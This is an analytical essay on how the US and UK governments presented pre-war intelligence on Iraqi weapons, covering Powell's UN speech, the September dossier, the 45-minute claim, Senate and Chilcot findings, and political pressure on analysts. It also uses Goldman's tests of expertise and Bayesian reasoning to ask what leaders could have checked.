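Powell took more trouble over his evidence. The CIA began drafting his speech in December 2002, and White House staff sent it back for more detail and later asked for a stronger nuclear section. Powell then spent several days at CIA headquarters going through it. A State Department official recalled a rule against including anything from a single source, but a CIA analyst and another official who worked on the speech had never heard of it. INR listed 38 items as weak or unsubstantiated, and the drafters removed or fixed 28 of them.

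On 5 February 2003 Powell told the Council that every statement he made was "backed up by sources, solid sources". The Senate committee checked the new material in the speech against the underlying reports and found several places where it went further:

- Powell said "sources" had described a missile brigade hiding biological warheads in palm groves. The agencies could give the committee only one report.
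- He said Iraq had moved chemical weapons through a site at al-Musayyib for at least three years. Satellite images showed possible movements only in the spring of 2002. State Department speechwriters had reworked a CIA line about activity there since 1999.
- He said Iraq had scraped away the soil at the site to hide chemical traces. The analysts had written that this was a common fire precaution at ammunition depots, though it could also hide evidence.
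- He showed trucks at a vaccine institute and called them something "we almost never see". An analyst who had reviewed older images thought such traffic was routine, but his agency had no procedure for settling the disagreement and sent the firmer view forward.

Powell also cited four human sources for the mobile laboratories. When the specialist who had met Curveball emailed his doubts, the deputy chief of the CIA's Iraq task force replied that "this war's going to happen regardless of what Curve Ball said or didn't say". In the same email he offered to discuss the problem and said they owed "somebody" a warning if the specialist honestly had reservations. The deputy chief later told the Senate committee that he knew about the coming war only from the newspapers and had been trying to calm a friend. The two men met that evening, and the specialist remembered hearing that the speech was too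 far along to change. The deputy chief, who thought the analysts already knew about the doubts, took no further action.

The Pentagon had declared another of the four sources a fabricator. An officer who knew this attended two of the drafting meetings, but the group did not discuss who the source was, and the officer did not recognise the source from the draft. The CIA approved all the intelligence in the final speech. The Senate committee concluded that the agency should have warned Powell about the sources. Powell was responsible for what he told the Council, but he had asked the right people to check it, and he did not hear about the doubts.

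### The September dossier

The Joint Intelligence Committee had warned British ministers repeatedly that its evidence was thin. In March 2002 it called the intelligence on Iraq's weapons "sporadic and patchy". In August it wrote that it knew "little about Iraq's CBW [chemical and biological weapons] work since late 1998". On 9 September it still described the intelligence as "limited" and said much of its paper necessarily rested on judgment.

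Scarlett's drafters kept many of the JIC's conclusions but not these warnings. They offered the public only a general remark that intelligence rarely gives a complete account of activities people are trying to hide. The House of Commons Foreign Affairs Committee thought the language was in places "more assertive" than is traditional in intelligence documents.

Blair went further in the two texts that were his own. In the foreword, he called Iraq's weapons production "beyond doubt", which the JIC had never done. An earlier draft of the foreword had conceded that Saddam could not launch a nuclear attack on London, but the published version omitted this. On 24 September Blair told the Commons that the intelligence picture was "extensive, detailed and authoritative". PBS (2004) quotes the Butler committee's view that this description may have reinforced an impression of "fuller and firmer intelligence"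 than the government had. New reports had made the JIC more confident over the summer, but no JIC paper had called the evidence extensive.

The JIC had accepted ownership of the dossier but did not insist on its own warnings. Scarlett later told the Chilcot Inquiry that he had regarded the foreword as an "overtly political" statement in the prime minister's own words, which was not his to change. The Iraq Inquiry's *Iraq WMD assessments, July to September 2002* quotes evidence from Sir Richard Dearlove, then chief of SIS, who was asked about dropped caveats and said he was happy with what the dossier said, given what they believed at the time. Chilcot's team concluded that the JIC should have told Blair that the intelligence did not put the matter beyond doubt. A foreword to a JIC document carries the committee's authority, whoever signs it, and almost nobody outside government could tell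 which judgments were the JIC's and which were Blair's.

The Butler committee blamed the loss of caveats partly on the decision to use one document to both report intelligence and argue for a policy. The Iraq Inquiry agreed because analysts word their findings carefully so that nobody relies on the evidence more than it justifies, while ministers arrange the evidence to support an argument.

No one can now say who was responsible for every change. The New Statesman (2008) reported that a tribunal had criticised the government for having no record of "who drafted what". A Cabinet Office director told the tribunal that some substantial changes may have followed spoken comments from communications staff.

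### The 45-minute claim

The original report, which SIS issued on 30 August 2002, came from an established source who was passing on what a senior Iraqi officer had said. The Senate committee saw what was probably the same information in a report from a foreign service. According to this intelligence, Iraqi forces took an average of 20 minutes, and at most 45, to move chemical and biological munitions into place for an attack. The claim assumed that Iraq had such munitions.

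The JIC wrote in its paper of 9 September that such munitions "could be with military units and ready for firing within 20-45 minutes". The Butler committee pointed out that the JIC had written this paper for military planners, who needed precautionary judgments. An officer preparing troops to face Iraqi artillery should take a thinly sourced warning seriously, because ignoring it could get soldiers killed, but a member of the public deciding whether to support a war needs to know how likely the warning is to be true.

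The claim appeared four times in the dossier, once in Blair's foreword. The drafters changed "munitions" to "weapons" and used only the 45-minute figure, which was the less alarming end of the range. In a draft of the main text, they wrote that the Iraqi military "may be able" to deploy the weapons in that time. On 17 September Alastair Campbell, Blair's communications director, told Scarlett that "may" was weaker than the wording in the summary. Scarlett, who was responsible for the text, replied that he had tightened the language, and the published version read "are able". The Iraq Inquiry records that Brian Jones's branch of the Defence Intelligence Staff did not object to including the claim, but preferred the more cautious "intelligence suggests" to "we judge".

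The most important omission was the type of weapon. Scarlett and his colleagues took the report to mean battlefield munitions such as mortar shells, but the dossier did not say so. Elsewhere it said Iraq had missiles that could reach Cyprus, where Britain has military bases. As Salon (2004) noted, readers could take the claim to mean that Saddam could launch missiles at Cyprus or Israel within 45 minutes. London's *Evening Standard* ran the headline "45 minutes from attack" on the day of publication, and the *Sun* followed with "Brits 45 mins from doom". The government did not correct them. According to Press Gazette, Blair said he learned only after the war that the claim referred to battlefield weapons. Editors who answered a letter from Lord Butler said nobody had briefed them before publication, though some journalists were directed to parts of the foreword afterwards.

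The New Statesman (2007) also questioned how the claim got into the dossier, arguing that it entered the draft immediately after a meeting on 9 September at which people writing the public dossier saw the intelligence. But the JIC finished its own paper that day, so the timing fits an innocent explanation equally well. In a reply quoted by the Iraq Inquiry, the Foreign Office said the JIC had used the report as soon as it became available. The Foreign Affairs Committee had objected that one uncorroborated source did not justify the report's prominence, but the Foreign Office defended it because the report came from an "established, reliable and long-standing" line of reporting.

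The Butler committee said that the JIC should not have included the claim in the dossier without stating what it referred to, and that the claim's vagueness had led people to suspect that the drafters chose it for its "eye-catching character". The committee found no evidence of deliberate distortion. The Foreign Office's defence did not last, because SIS came to doubt the source's chain of informants and withdrew the reporting. The Foreign Secretary told Parliament this in October 2004 (Hansard (2004) has the statement made in the Lords).

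### The Senate compares words with intelligence

Democratic staff in the House of Representatives made an early attempt to measure the gap in the United States. Their account, in the Congressional Record (2004), covers 237 statements by five senior officials that the staff judged misleading when made. It excludes statements that accurately reflected the agencies' views and only later proved wrong.

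The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Whether Public Statements Regarding Iraq by U.S. Government Officials Were Substantiated* (2008) carried more authority. Crail (2008) explains in *Senate Committee Completes Iraq Intel Probe* that the committee concentrated on five speeches, three by Bush and one each by Cheney and Powell. It also examined other statements senior officials made between the summer of 2002 and March 2003, and compared all of this material with hundreds of finished intelligence documents from before the war. A statement counted as substantiated if the intelligence agencies had said the same thing, even when the agencies were wrong.

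The main findings below come from Crail and from the floor statement by the committee's Democratic chairman, Rockefeller (2008), in *Prewar Iraq Intelligence*.

| What officials claimed | What the committee found |
|---|---|
| Iraq had chemical and biological weapons | Generally substantiated, though officials often sounded more certain than the agencies |
| Iraq was producing chemical weapons (Bush and Cheney, before the NIE) | Did not reflect the agencies' uncertainty |
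| Iraq had underground weapons sites too deep for air strikes (Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld) | Not substantiated |
| Iraq and al-Qaeda were partners, or Iraq had given al-Qaeda weapons training | Not substantiated |
| The September 11 hijacker Mohamed Atta met an Iraqi intelligence officer in Prague (Cheney) | Not confirmed by the agencies |
| Saddam was prepared to give such weapons to terrorists for attacks on the United States | Contradicted by the intelligence |
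| Predictions about Iraq after the war (Bush and Cheney) | Did not reflect the agencies' concerns |

The committee found that the statements on nuclear weapons had some support but did not convey how much the agencies disagreed. Rockefeller told the Senate that the intelligence "often contradicted" what the administration said, but only the committee's conclusion about arming terrorists used the word "contradicted". That conclusion is the most serious for Bush and Cheney because they cannot blame the contradiction on the NIE. The public could not have noticed it at the time because the white paper had left out the agencies' judgment about when Saddam might turn to terrorism.

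Rockefeller blamed secrecy law for part of the problem. A president can declassify intelligence that supports his policy, while anyone who reveals classified doubts about that intelligence risks prosecution. A senator who had read the Energy Department's dissent in the NIE could not simply quote it in reply to a speech.

The Republican minority objected that the committee had looked only at finished intelligence, although senior officials saw much more. The criticism is fair, because an official might have read a raw report that supported a claim missing from the finished papers, or equally one that undermined it. A committee aide told the Los Angeles Times, in *Verdict mixed on Iraq claims*, that trying to work out what policymakers had known was "inherently problematic".

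The Republicans also complained that the majority had shut them out of the drafting and ignored similar statements by Democrats and the Clinton administration. Rockefeller answered that members of Congress had less access to intelligence and were not the ones pressing for an invasion. The committee approved the report 10 to 5, so at least two of its seven Republicans supported it.

The minority's complaint about procedure is harder to answer. According to Crail, the minority said that the committee had not let the officials respond to its judgments about their statements. The committee compared those statements with the intelligence and published its findings, but it did not make the officials explain why the caveats were missing. Accountability in Bovens's sense requires that explanation. Rockefeller said the committee had reached no judgment on why the caveats were missing.

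## What leaders could have checked

Bush and Blair had access to the caveats that the public never saw. Even so, neither man could judge for himself whether a defector had really worked on a mobile plant, or how thick the wall of a centrifuge should be. The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asked what people in this position can still test. He was answering another philosopher, John Hardwig, who had called a layperson's trust in an expert necessarily blind. Goldman replied that someone who lacks the expert's reasons for a conclusion may still have reasons to think that the expert has good ones. He listed five kinds of evidence that could help a layperson choose between two experts who disagree:

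- the arguments each expert gives, and how well each answers the other
- agreement from further experts
- what other experts think of the two, including their formal credentials
- the experts' interests and biases
- their track records

Goldman's layperson already knows that the experts disagree, but a leader in 2002 usually heard one conclusion and first had to find out whether anyone disputed it. Agencies did dispute some conclusions: the Energy Department on the aluminium tubes, INR on the nuclear programme and the Air Force on the drones. From late 2002, UN inspectors were also producing their own evidence.

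### Arguments, credentials and interests

Goldman thinks a listener can learn something from a debate he only partly understands. If one expert has an answer to every objection and the other does not, the first probably knows more. This is weak evidence, because a well-coached speaker can sound better informed than he is. It would still have been useful in the tubes dispute. A listener with no engineering knowledge could have noticed that the CIA's analyst could not say which centrifuge Iraq was supposed to be building. But the two sides argued mostly among analysts, where leaders could not hear them.

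Laypeople can go wrong when they judge the evidence themselves. The Iraq Inquiry's *Iraq WMD assessments, October 2002 to March 2003* (2016) records that Donald Anderson, who chaired the House of Commons Foreign Affairs Committee, found the satellite images in Powell's speech "especially 'compelling'". But Hans Blix, the chief UN weapons inspector, told the Security Council on 14 February that the supposed signs of a clean-up before inspections could have another explanation. In March, Scarlett also wrote that the JIC itself had not relied on images for its case on chemical and biological weapons, because so many of the plants had civilian uses too.

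Credentials were easier to check. A leader could ask which agency employed the specialists on a subject and what they thought. On centrifuges and drones, the leader would have learned that the specialists dissented. Asking would have helped little on the mobile laboratories, where no agency had recorded a significant dissent.

Goldman cites a study of research on cancer drugs to show how much interests can matter. Studies with non-profit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions 38% of the time, and drug companies' studies did so 5% of the time. In the Iraqi case, checking for interests gave reason to doubt sources on both sides. Exiles who wanted Saddam overthrown had a motive to exaggerate, and Saddam's officials had an equally obvious motive to deny everything. SIS also gave its own agents a motive to report what their case officers hoped to hear. The Iraq Inquiry found that by 20 February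 2003 SIS had told its best-placed sources how important a major find would be in the next two weeks.

### When agreement counts

The most common defence of the Iraq assessments is that almost everyone agreed with them. Goldman shows when a second expert's agreement adds anything. It does so only if the second expert is more likely to agree with the first when the first is right than when the first is wrong:

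P(second believes it | first believes it, and it is true) > P(second believes it | first believes it, and it is false)

If a foreign service believes whatever the CIA tells it, its agreement is no evidence that the CIA is right. The same can be true of a service that sometimes disagrees. Suppose the service accepts 80% of the CIA's true claims and 80% of its false ones. It looks independent because it rejects some claims, but its agreement doesn't make a claim any more likely to be true. If it accepted 80% of the true claims and only 40% of the false ones, its agreement would double the odds that a claim was true.

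At the start of March 2003 Scarlett flew to Mexico and Chile with Sir David Manning, Blair's foreign policy adviser, to win votes in the Security Council. According to the Iraq Inquiry, he told the Mexican president that Britain's allies, including the Europeans, had no serious differences of substance with Britain. He told the Chilean president that the French assessment was similar, apart from details such as how far Saddam could turn his agents into weapons. Ten days earlier, Blix had told Blair that the French and Germans were unsure about the mobile laboratories. London and Washington were also relying mainly on the same man, Curveball, for intelligence on them.

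Blair could have asked whether the French had their own source or were relying on someone else's. An agency can usually answer that without naming an agent. The answer would have been incomplete, since services often do not know where their partners' material originated. But even if the answer had been "we don't know", Blair would have known not to count the French as independent confirmation.

### Robin Cook's hour with Scarlett

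On 6 February 2003 Blair asked Scarlett to brief Cabinet ministers in small groups. The written brief started from the September dossier and stated that there was "very little significant new intelligence" on Iraq's capabilities since then. Lord Turnbull, who was Cabinet Secretary, later told the Iraq Inquiry that the intelligence presentation had strongly influenced how ministers saw the matter.

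Robin Cook, the Leader of the House of Commons, had an advantage over most of them because he had been Foreign Secretary from 1997 to 2001. In evidence that the Acronym Institute reproduces, he recalled that the government was then fairly confident Saddam had neither a nuclear capability nor long-range missiles, and had at one point considered closing both files. He met Scarlett for about an hour on 20 February and asked how the threat from battlefield weapons compared with that from missiles able to hit foreign cities, and how good Iraq was at putting its agents into weapons. He also asked whether containment, the policy of restraining Saddam with sanctions and the threat of force, had worked, and whether the programmes had developed since 1998.

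Cook came away thinking that Saddam probably had no weapons he could use against a city. Scarlett told the Iraq Inquiry that Cook had asked for more detail than other ministers and had interpreted the intelligence differently but not disputed it. The two men left different accounts of what Scarlett said. *Blair "Knew Iraq Had No WMD"* (Cracknell, 2003) reported that Cook wrote that Scarlett had "assented" to his conclusion. Scarlett wrote in his minute that he told Cook Iraq could deliver chemical or biological agents with its 650 km missiles, and that one hit on an Israeli city could cause large civilian casualties. Neither account is neutral, because Scarlett wrote his minute in June 2003, when the war was already controversial, and Cook published his diary after resigning over the war.

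Nigel Morris, who also reported on the diary, writes that Cook gave Blair his conclusion on 5 March but accepted that Saddam probably had several thousand battlefield munitions. Cook resigned on 17 March and told the Commons much the same. He was wrong about the battlefield munitions, but his questions had brought him closer to the truth than his colleagues, and he had seen no raw report that they could not have asked about. He had asked what kind of weapons the intelligence meant. Blair, by his own account, had not known which kind the 45-minute claim referred to. The Acronym Institute's *I am bound to say that I was surprised by that answer* (2004) takes its title from Cook's response in the Commons.

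### The senators who read the NIE

Members of Congress could have made a simpler check by reading the whole NIE. It ran to 92 pages, and any member, or any aide with a security clearance, could see it. Nobody knows how many read it. The Hill's *Few senators read Iraq NIE report* recalls that the Washington Post counted six senators in 2004, citing sign-in logs, and that the Intelligence Committee later denied any such record existed. When The Hill asked the senators who had voted, 22 said they had read the document first, eight Republicans and 14 Democrats. The offices of 38 said they had not, or could not recall. A former senior aide insisted the number was below ten. By then it was embarrassing not to have read it, and Senator John Edwards had said he had read it and then taken that back.

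The Senate authorised force by 77 votes to 23, and senators who had read the NIE voted on both sides. According to PolitiFact's *When a briefing isn't as good as a book*, Bob Graham, the Democrat who chaired the Intelligence Committee, voted no and cited the dissents, chiefly those of the State and Energy Departments. Patrick Leahy told The Hill that what he read was enough to make him vote no. Joseph Biden read it and voted yes. Pat Roberts read it and concluded that Iraq had the weapons. John Kerry, who also voted yes, had read only the summary because senior officials had briefed him in person and he "got it from them straight".

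These cases are too few to show that reading the NIE changed votes, and senators with doubts may have been more likely to read it. Graham and Roberts could both cite the text. In it, specialists objected to the nuclear claims, but the agencies were confident that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. A reader concerned mainly about those weapons would have had to give much weight to the agencies' caveat about the chemical stockpile to come away doubtful.

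### The inspectors test the intelligence

Goldman thinks an expert's track record may be the best evidence a layperson can get. He argues that people who cannot judge an expert's current answer can still judge some of the old ones, because a claim can be beyond a layperson at one time and obvious at another. Only an astronomer can say today whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day will be able to see whether it happens. Similarly, once inspectors have opened a suspected hiding place, a prime minister can see as well as an analyst whether the tip was right.

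Inspections resumed on 27 November 2002. The IAEA handled nuclear questions, and the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC), led by Blix, handled chemical and biological weapons and missiles. Britain sent the inspectors intelligence on 19 sites. The Iraq Inquiry notes that UNMOVIC visited seven, partly examined an eighth and searched a ninth with ground-penetrating radar. On 12 February 2003, the SIS chief's office told Manning that British tips had a low success rate but had led to two of UNMOVIC's three finds in more than 550 inspections. British intelligence had helped locate illegally imported rocket engines and a scientist's hidden papers on old nuclear work. ElBaradei told the Security Council that nothing in those papers changed what the IAEA already believed. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Hans Blix says US and Britain relied on flawed information*,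 Blix's teams checked around three dozen sites that British and American intelligence had said contained banned weapons, and found no evidence of any.

When Blair met Blix on 6 February, Blix reminded him that materials that earlier inspectors had called unaccounted for were not necessarily still in Iraq. Blair answered that Saddam should prove it if he had little or nothing. They spoke by telephone on 20 February, the day of Cook's briefing. Blix said the intelligence he had received was "not all that compelling", and that it would be "paradoxical and absurd" for 250,000 men to invade and find very little. Blair replied that the intelligence was clear that Saddam had "reconstituted his WMD programme".

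SIS files show that by 18 February its officers were already describing one source of that intelligence, the "new source on trial" of the previous September, as a man who had lied to them over a period of time. The Iraq Inquiry established that SIS did not tell Downing Street. Blair could not have discovered this himself, but he knew how the tips had turned out, which gave him a reason to ask SIS whether it still trusted its sources.

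In the same call, Blix told Blair that he still tended to think Iraq was hiding some weapons. On 7 March he reported for UNMOVIC that his teams could inspect anywhere in Iraq without notice. Teams looking for the mobile laboratories had found food-testing vehicles and containers of seed-processing equipment. They had found no underground plants. He estimated that resolving the main remaining questions would take months, even if Iraq cooperated.

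### How much an empty search should change a leader's mind

Suppose that in November 2002 a leader was 90% sure that Iraq had banned weapons, and thought that inspectors would have an 80% chance of finding them if they existed. Imagine 100 countries that look just like Iraq to him. Ninety have weapons, and in 18 of those the inspectors miss them. Ten have none, and there the inspectors find nothing either. Finding nothing therefore leaves 28 possible countries, of which 18 have weapons:

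0.9 × 0.2 / (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 1) = 0.18 / 0.28 ≈ 64%

The leader should still think Iraq probably has weapons, but his estimate of the probability has fallen from nine in ten to less than two in three. The size of the drop depends almost entirely on how well he thinks Iraq can hide weapons.

| Chance that inspectors would find real weapons | Belief after they find nothing |
|---|---|
| 80% | 64% |
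| 50% | 82% |
| 20% | 88% |
| 0% | 90% |

Leaders should have assessed each type of weapon separately. Iraq could have moved a few drums of anthrax in a lorry, so a failure to find them meant little. A centrifuge plant contains thousands of machines and is much harder to hide. The inspections should therefore have weakened the belief that Iraq had a nuclear programme far more than the belief that it still had some biological or chemical weapons.

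A leader may also be unsure how well Iraq hides its weapons. Suppose he thinks Iraq is equally likely to be an ordinary hider or a skilled one, and that a search would find an ordinary hider's weapons 80% of the time and a skilled hider's 10% of the time. An empty search lowers his belief that Iraq has weapons only to 83%. It also raises his belief that Iraq, if it has weapons, is a skilled hider from 50% to 82%, so he will learn less from the next search. After a second empty search of the same quality, he would still be 79% sure that Iraq has weapons. If he had assumed from the start that Iraq was an ordinary hider, the two searches would have lowered his belief to about 26%.

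This was not irrational, and British officials reasoned in much the same way. The JIC had warned in October 2002, before the inspectors arrived, that Iraq might well prevent them from finding conclusive evidence, so it did not invent the explanation afterwards. But the explanation became hard to test. On 30 January Scarlett wrote to Manning that he was struck by how Iraq could keep moving materials and papers around the country without a major slip. He added that Saddam's circle, "oddly", did not seem worried about leaks from the thousands of people who must know. Their lack of worry would have made sense if there were no weapons to leak about.

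Nobody in London really put the chance of a find at zero. In its 12 February update, SIS urged more inspections because it expected that inspectors would either find something or be refused entry. Anyone who would have treated a find as proof had to treat a failed search as at least slight evidence to the contrary. The practical remedy is to write down the chance of a find before the search begins, because once a search has failed it is too easy to decide that it was never likely to succeed.

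### The Niger documents and the State of the Union

In one case an outside body settled a question that the agencies had left open for months. In the NIE, American agencies wrote that Iraq had begun "vigorously trying to procure" uranium ore and yellowcake, a uranium concentrate. In conclusions excerpted in OnTheIssues' *the Senate Intelligence Committee unanimous report on Iraq* (2004), the Senate committee found that this overstated what the agencies knew. It also faulted the CIA for not trying to get copies of documents about a supposed sale by Niger when they became available in October 2002. That month Tenet had the White House take a uranium claim out of Bush's Cincinnati speech because the reporting was weak.

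The claim returned in the State of the Union address on 28 January 2003, when Bush told Congress that the British government "has learned" that Saddam had recently sought significant quantities of uranium from Africa. The attribution made it sound as though Britain had established this as fact, although American analysts could not confirm the reports.

In February the United States gave the documents to the IAEA and warned that it had questions about some of the claims. The IAEA compared their format, contents and signatures with genuine correspondence from Niger's government, and questioned Iraq and Niger. On 7 March, ElBaradei announced in the IAEA's *The Status of Nuclear Inspections in Iraq* that the documents were "not authentic" and the allegations based on them unfounded. Four days later, American analysts wrote in the CIA's *Iraq's Reported Interest in Buying Uranium From Niger* (2003)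 that they did not dispute this. The check took about a month and needed no secret source. Anyone preparing the address could have asked whether an expert had examined the documents.

Iraq may still have looked for uranium in Africa, even though the documents were forged. An Iraqi official had visited Niger in 1999, and the Butler committee concluded that Britain had separate intelligence that the visit was about uranium. The committee called Bush's sentence well founded. The IAEA saw no indication that Iraq had tried to import uranium since 1990, and Tenet said in July 2003 that the sentence should not have been in the speech. Whatever the purpose of the visit, the American government had put the claim before Congress without checking documents it could have obtained in October.

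### The leaders' reply

Bush and Blair had a serious answer to all this. A leader who had applied Goldman's second test in good faith, by counting the experts on each side, would have found very few who disputed that Iraq had banned weapons. Every American agency accepted that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, and so did the JIC. The sceptics abroad mostly doubted particular claims. Even the inspectors were suspicious. On 6 February Blix told the British Foreign Secretary, Jack Straw, that Iraq "definitely possessed the ability to jump-start" its biological programmes, and ElBaradei called the uranium reports disturbing, a month before he exposed the documents as forgeries.

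Iraq's record also counted against it. Inspectors had been in the country for four years before much of its biological programme came to light in 1995, after Saddam's son-in-law defected. On 27 January 2003 Blix reported that Iraq's new declaration mostly reprinted old papers. It left out enough bacterial growth medium to produce about 5,000 litres of concentrated anthrax, and someone had renumbered the pages, apparently to hide the omission. An Iraqi air force document left some 6,500 chemical bombs unaccounted for. By March only 10 of the 38 people whom UNMOVIC had asked for private interviews had accepted its terms. Some of this may have had an innocent explanation. Scientists may have feared the regime whatever they knew, and Blix later suggested, in remarks that the IAEA published, that Saddam was bluffing his neighbours into thinking he had such weapons. In early 2003, though, concealment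 was a reasonable guess.

Waiting also had drawbacks. The Iraq Inquiry's *Development of UK strategy and options, 1 February to 7 March 2003* records Blair telling the Commons on 3 February that if the world threatened force and then backed down, it would have to face Saddam later from a weaker position, and other hostile states and terrorists would learn from its retreat. He also told Blix that sanctions were making ordinary Iraqis miserable. Blix thought that outside pressure had probably made Iraq cooperate, and much of that pressure came from an army that could not stay in the desert indefinitely.

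This reply better defends the belief that Iraq probably had some banned weapons or programmes than the decision to continue towards war in March, when the inspectors had asked for months more. The *Conclusions* of Chilcot's Iraq Inquiry state that diplomatic options remained and that the war was not a last resort. The British had nearly conceded the point on nuclear weapons, since their ambassador to the UN, Sir Jeremy Greenstock, told a private session on 7 March that there was no real evidence of non-compliance.

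According to the Associated Press (2010), Blair later told the Chilcot Inquiry that it was right to invade even if there was only a "possibility" that Saddam could develop such weapons. If a small risk is enough to justify war, a fall in probability from 90% to 64% makes no difference. That argument is coherent, but Blair had argued differently in the dossier's foreword, where he called the production of weapons "beyond doubt". Someone who would support a war at 90% might well oppose it at 64%, and the public could not have known that the probability should have fallen.

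The Iraq Inquiry found that ministers and officials had not challenged the intelligence, and thought Blix's report of 7 March "should certainly have prompted a review". Manning did ask Scarlett how strong the evidence was that Saddam possessed the weapons. Scarlett replied on 17 March, the day the Cabinet decided on war, and attributed the inspectors' failure to find weapons largely to Iraqi concealment. The JIC never formally approved his reply, and the Inquiry reports that the government could find no evidence that the final version went to anyone outside Downing Street.

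## Whether political pressure shaped the intelligence

If Bush and Blair pressed their agencies for a particular answer and got it, they cannot claim that the agencies misled them. Politicisation, which means slanting analysis towards what leaders want to hear, can happen with or without an order. The official inquiries found no evidence that politicisation had produced the judgments on Iraq's weapons, but several people who knew the system well thought the inquiries had looked for the wrong thing.

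### What the inquiries asked

The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence looked for analysts who had changed their judgments under pressure, and for officials who had tried to make them do so. In June 2003 its chairman, Pat Roberts, publicly asked anyone who knew of such a case to come forward. He repeated the request at least eight times by the end of the summer, once at a closed hearing in front of senior agency officials and many of the NIE's main drafters. Committee staff also asked analysts in interviews, and none said that either had happened with judgments about Iraq's weapons.

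Staff asked in particular about Cheney, who visited the CIA between five and eight times from September 2001 to February 2003. The head of CIA analysis, who sat in on most of the visits, said Cheney listened to the briefing before asking questions. Another CIA manager said there was "no question they had a point of view", but that Cheney's side wanted to know the evidence and did not push for a conclusion.

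The committee also followed up with five people who were said to know about pressure. One was an INR analyst who had objected to a line about Cuban biological weapons in a speech by the under secretary of state for arms control. The under secretary berated him and, six months later, asked that he be taken off his subject. INR left him in place. The dispute was not about Iraq. A Defense Intelligence Agency analyst said people generally understood which assessments the Pentagon's civilians would welcome, but he could not name one on Iraq that had changed as a result.

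Analysts also told the Robb–Silberman Commission that political pressure had not changed their judgments, but the commission added that they had worked in a climate that did not encourage scepticism. Its mandate did not cover how policymakers had used the intelligence. In Britain, Butler's committee compared JIC assessments with the reports behind them and found no sign that policy officials had skewed the judgments to suit policy. Chilcot's team found no evidence that Downing Street had improperly influenced the dossier's text, although Campbell had complained to Scarlett about the word "may".

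The analysts' denials of political pressure deserve some weight because some came from people who had lost the argument. An Energy Department analyst whose agency had dissented on the aluminium tubes had an obvious motive to blame politics, but he told the committee that "no one influenced me". However, analysts could not report pressure they had not noticed, and admitting to influence would have meant confessing to a professional failing, in one case in front of their superiors.

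### The Democrats' dissent

Three Democrats on the committee, John D. Rockefeller, Carl Levin and Richard Durbin, gave a different account in "additional views" attached to the 2004 report. PBS News Hour (2004) reported that Rockefeller thought the committee had defined pressure too narrowly. The three senators argued that officials had created pressure by announcing the answer in advance. On 26 September 2002, the day after analysts met to argue over the draft NIE, Rumsfeld told reporters that Iraq had the weapons and that "there isn't any debate about it". An analyst who expressed doubts after that would have been contradicting the defence secretary.

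They also pointed to repeated questioning. Richard Kerr, a former deputy director of the CIA who led an internal review of the Iraq intelligence, told *Vanity Fair* that officials had asked analysts "again and again to restate their judgments". Asked whether officials had kept requesting papers until they got the answer they wanted, he said there "may have been some of that". But he had told the committee's staff that nobody changed a judgment because of it.

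The CIA's ombudsman, who hears complaints of politicisation, investigated a June 2002 paper on Iraq and al-Qaeda. He spoke to about two dozen people. About six mentioned pressure from the administration, and several others implied it. He said he had not seen such "hammering" in 32 years at the agency. But when he asked whether anyone had pushed them towards a conclusion they were uncomfortable with, they all emphatically said no. Some thought the administration's questions had been fair, because they led analysts to information they had missed the first time.

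The most direct intervention came from the Pentagon's policy office under Douglas Feith. In the summer of 2002 his staff prepared a briefing that accused the agencies of overlooking links between Iraq and al-Qaeda. They showed it to Rumsfeld, then gave it to Tenet on 15 August without the slide that criticised the agencies' methods. Five days later, two of Feith's staff attended the meeting where analysts were finalising a new paper on the subject. On 16 September they briefed White House officials with the slide restored. Tenet did not learn of that briefing until March 2004.

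The analysts who attended the August meeting said it changed some of the text but none of their judgments. Officials seem to have pushed hardest on al-Qaeda, where the agencies mostly resisted, but the agencies made their worst mistakes on weapons, where there is less evidence of pressure. The head of CIA analysis said all the repeated questioning she knew of concerned terrorism, though Kerr's team had seen many questions about weapons too. This pattern is a problem for the senators' argument, because if pressure had been the main cause of error, the agencies should have made worse mistakes on al-Qaeda than on chemical weapons.

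Even on terrorism, though, the analysts were somewhat affected. The CIA described its June 2002 paper as "purposefully aggressive" in looking for connections. The committee blamed this on the fear of missing another attack like those of 11 September.

### How analysis can bend without an order

Direct politicisation is easy to recognise. In *What They Want to Hear*, Curlee (2026) describes an incident in Baghdad in March 2005, when she was a junior CIA analyst. A general due to speak to Bush within the hour sat down at her laptop, deleted a graph that showed attacks rising, and told her to print the result, which she did.

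Paul Pillar, who coordinated the US intelligence agencies' work on the Near East and South Asia from 2000 to 2005, thinks direct pressure on analysts is rare, and that the inquiries found nothing because they asked analysts about little else. He made this case in *Foreign Affairs* in 2006. In a Council on Foreign Relations talk that year, *Intelligence, Policy, and the War in Iraq*, he described several indirect ways for political pressure to shape intelligence.

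One way political pressure can shape intelligence is through the choice of questions. If officials keep asking for evidence that Iraq has a weapon and never for evidence that it has not, agencies will assign their analysts to the first question. Suppose that each search of the files has a 10% chance of turning up something that looks incriminating but is not. After ten searches, the chance of at least one false lead is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%, even if every analyst judges the material honestly.

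Political pressure can also act through uneven scrutiny. Pillar says that drafts which suited current policy got through review more easily than drafts which did not, and that Robb–Silberman noted this without examining the cause. His explanation is that managers wanted to avoid the unpleasantness of giving policymakers unwelcome papers. Suppose analysts write 50 alarming drafts and 50 reassuring ones, all equally well supported. If managers hold back a fifth of the alarming drafts and three fifths of the reassuring ones, leaders will receive 40 alarming papers and 20 reassuring ones. Two thirds of what they read will be alarming, even if no analyst changes a draft.

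Analysts who expect a war whatever they report have a further reason to lean towards alarm, because a false warning would not change whether the war happens, while missing real weapons could get soldiers killed. The deputy chief of the CIA's Iraq task force had written that the war would happen whatever Curveball said. The political scientist Joshua Rovner gives a similar example in *Fixing the Facts or Missing the Mark* (Foreign Policy Research Institute, 2011). Tyler Drumheller, who ran the CIA's European division, spent months trying to reach Iraq's foreign minister, Naji Sabri, whom French intelligence had recruited. Sabri had reported through intermediaries that Iraq had no mobile biological plants. By Rovner's account, the agency showed no interest, and someone told one of Drumheller's subordinates that the issue was no longer intelligence but "regime change".

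Pillar has an interest in sharing the blame with those above him, because his post was responsible for the October 2002 white paper, which left out caveats. But he conceded to his audience that without politicisation the agencies' judgments on weapons would not have been fundamentally different, though analysts would have "trimmed and emphasized" things a little differently. He was harshest about Iraq's supposed alliance with al-Qaeda, which he called "a manufactured issue".

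### Did the belief come before the pressure?

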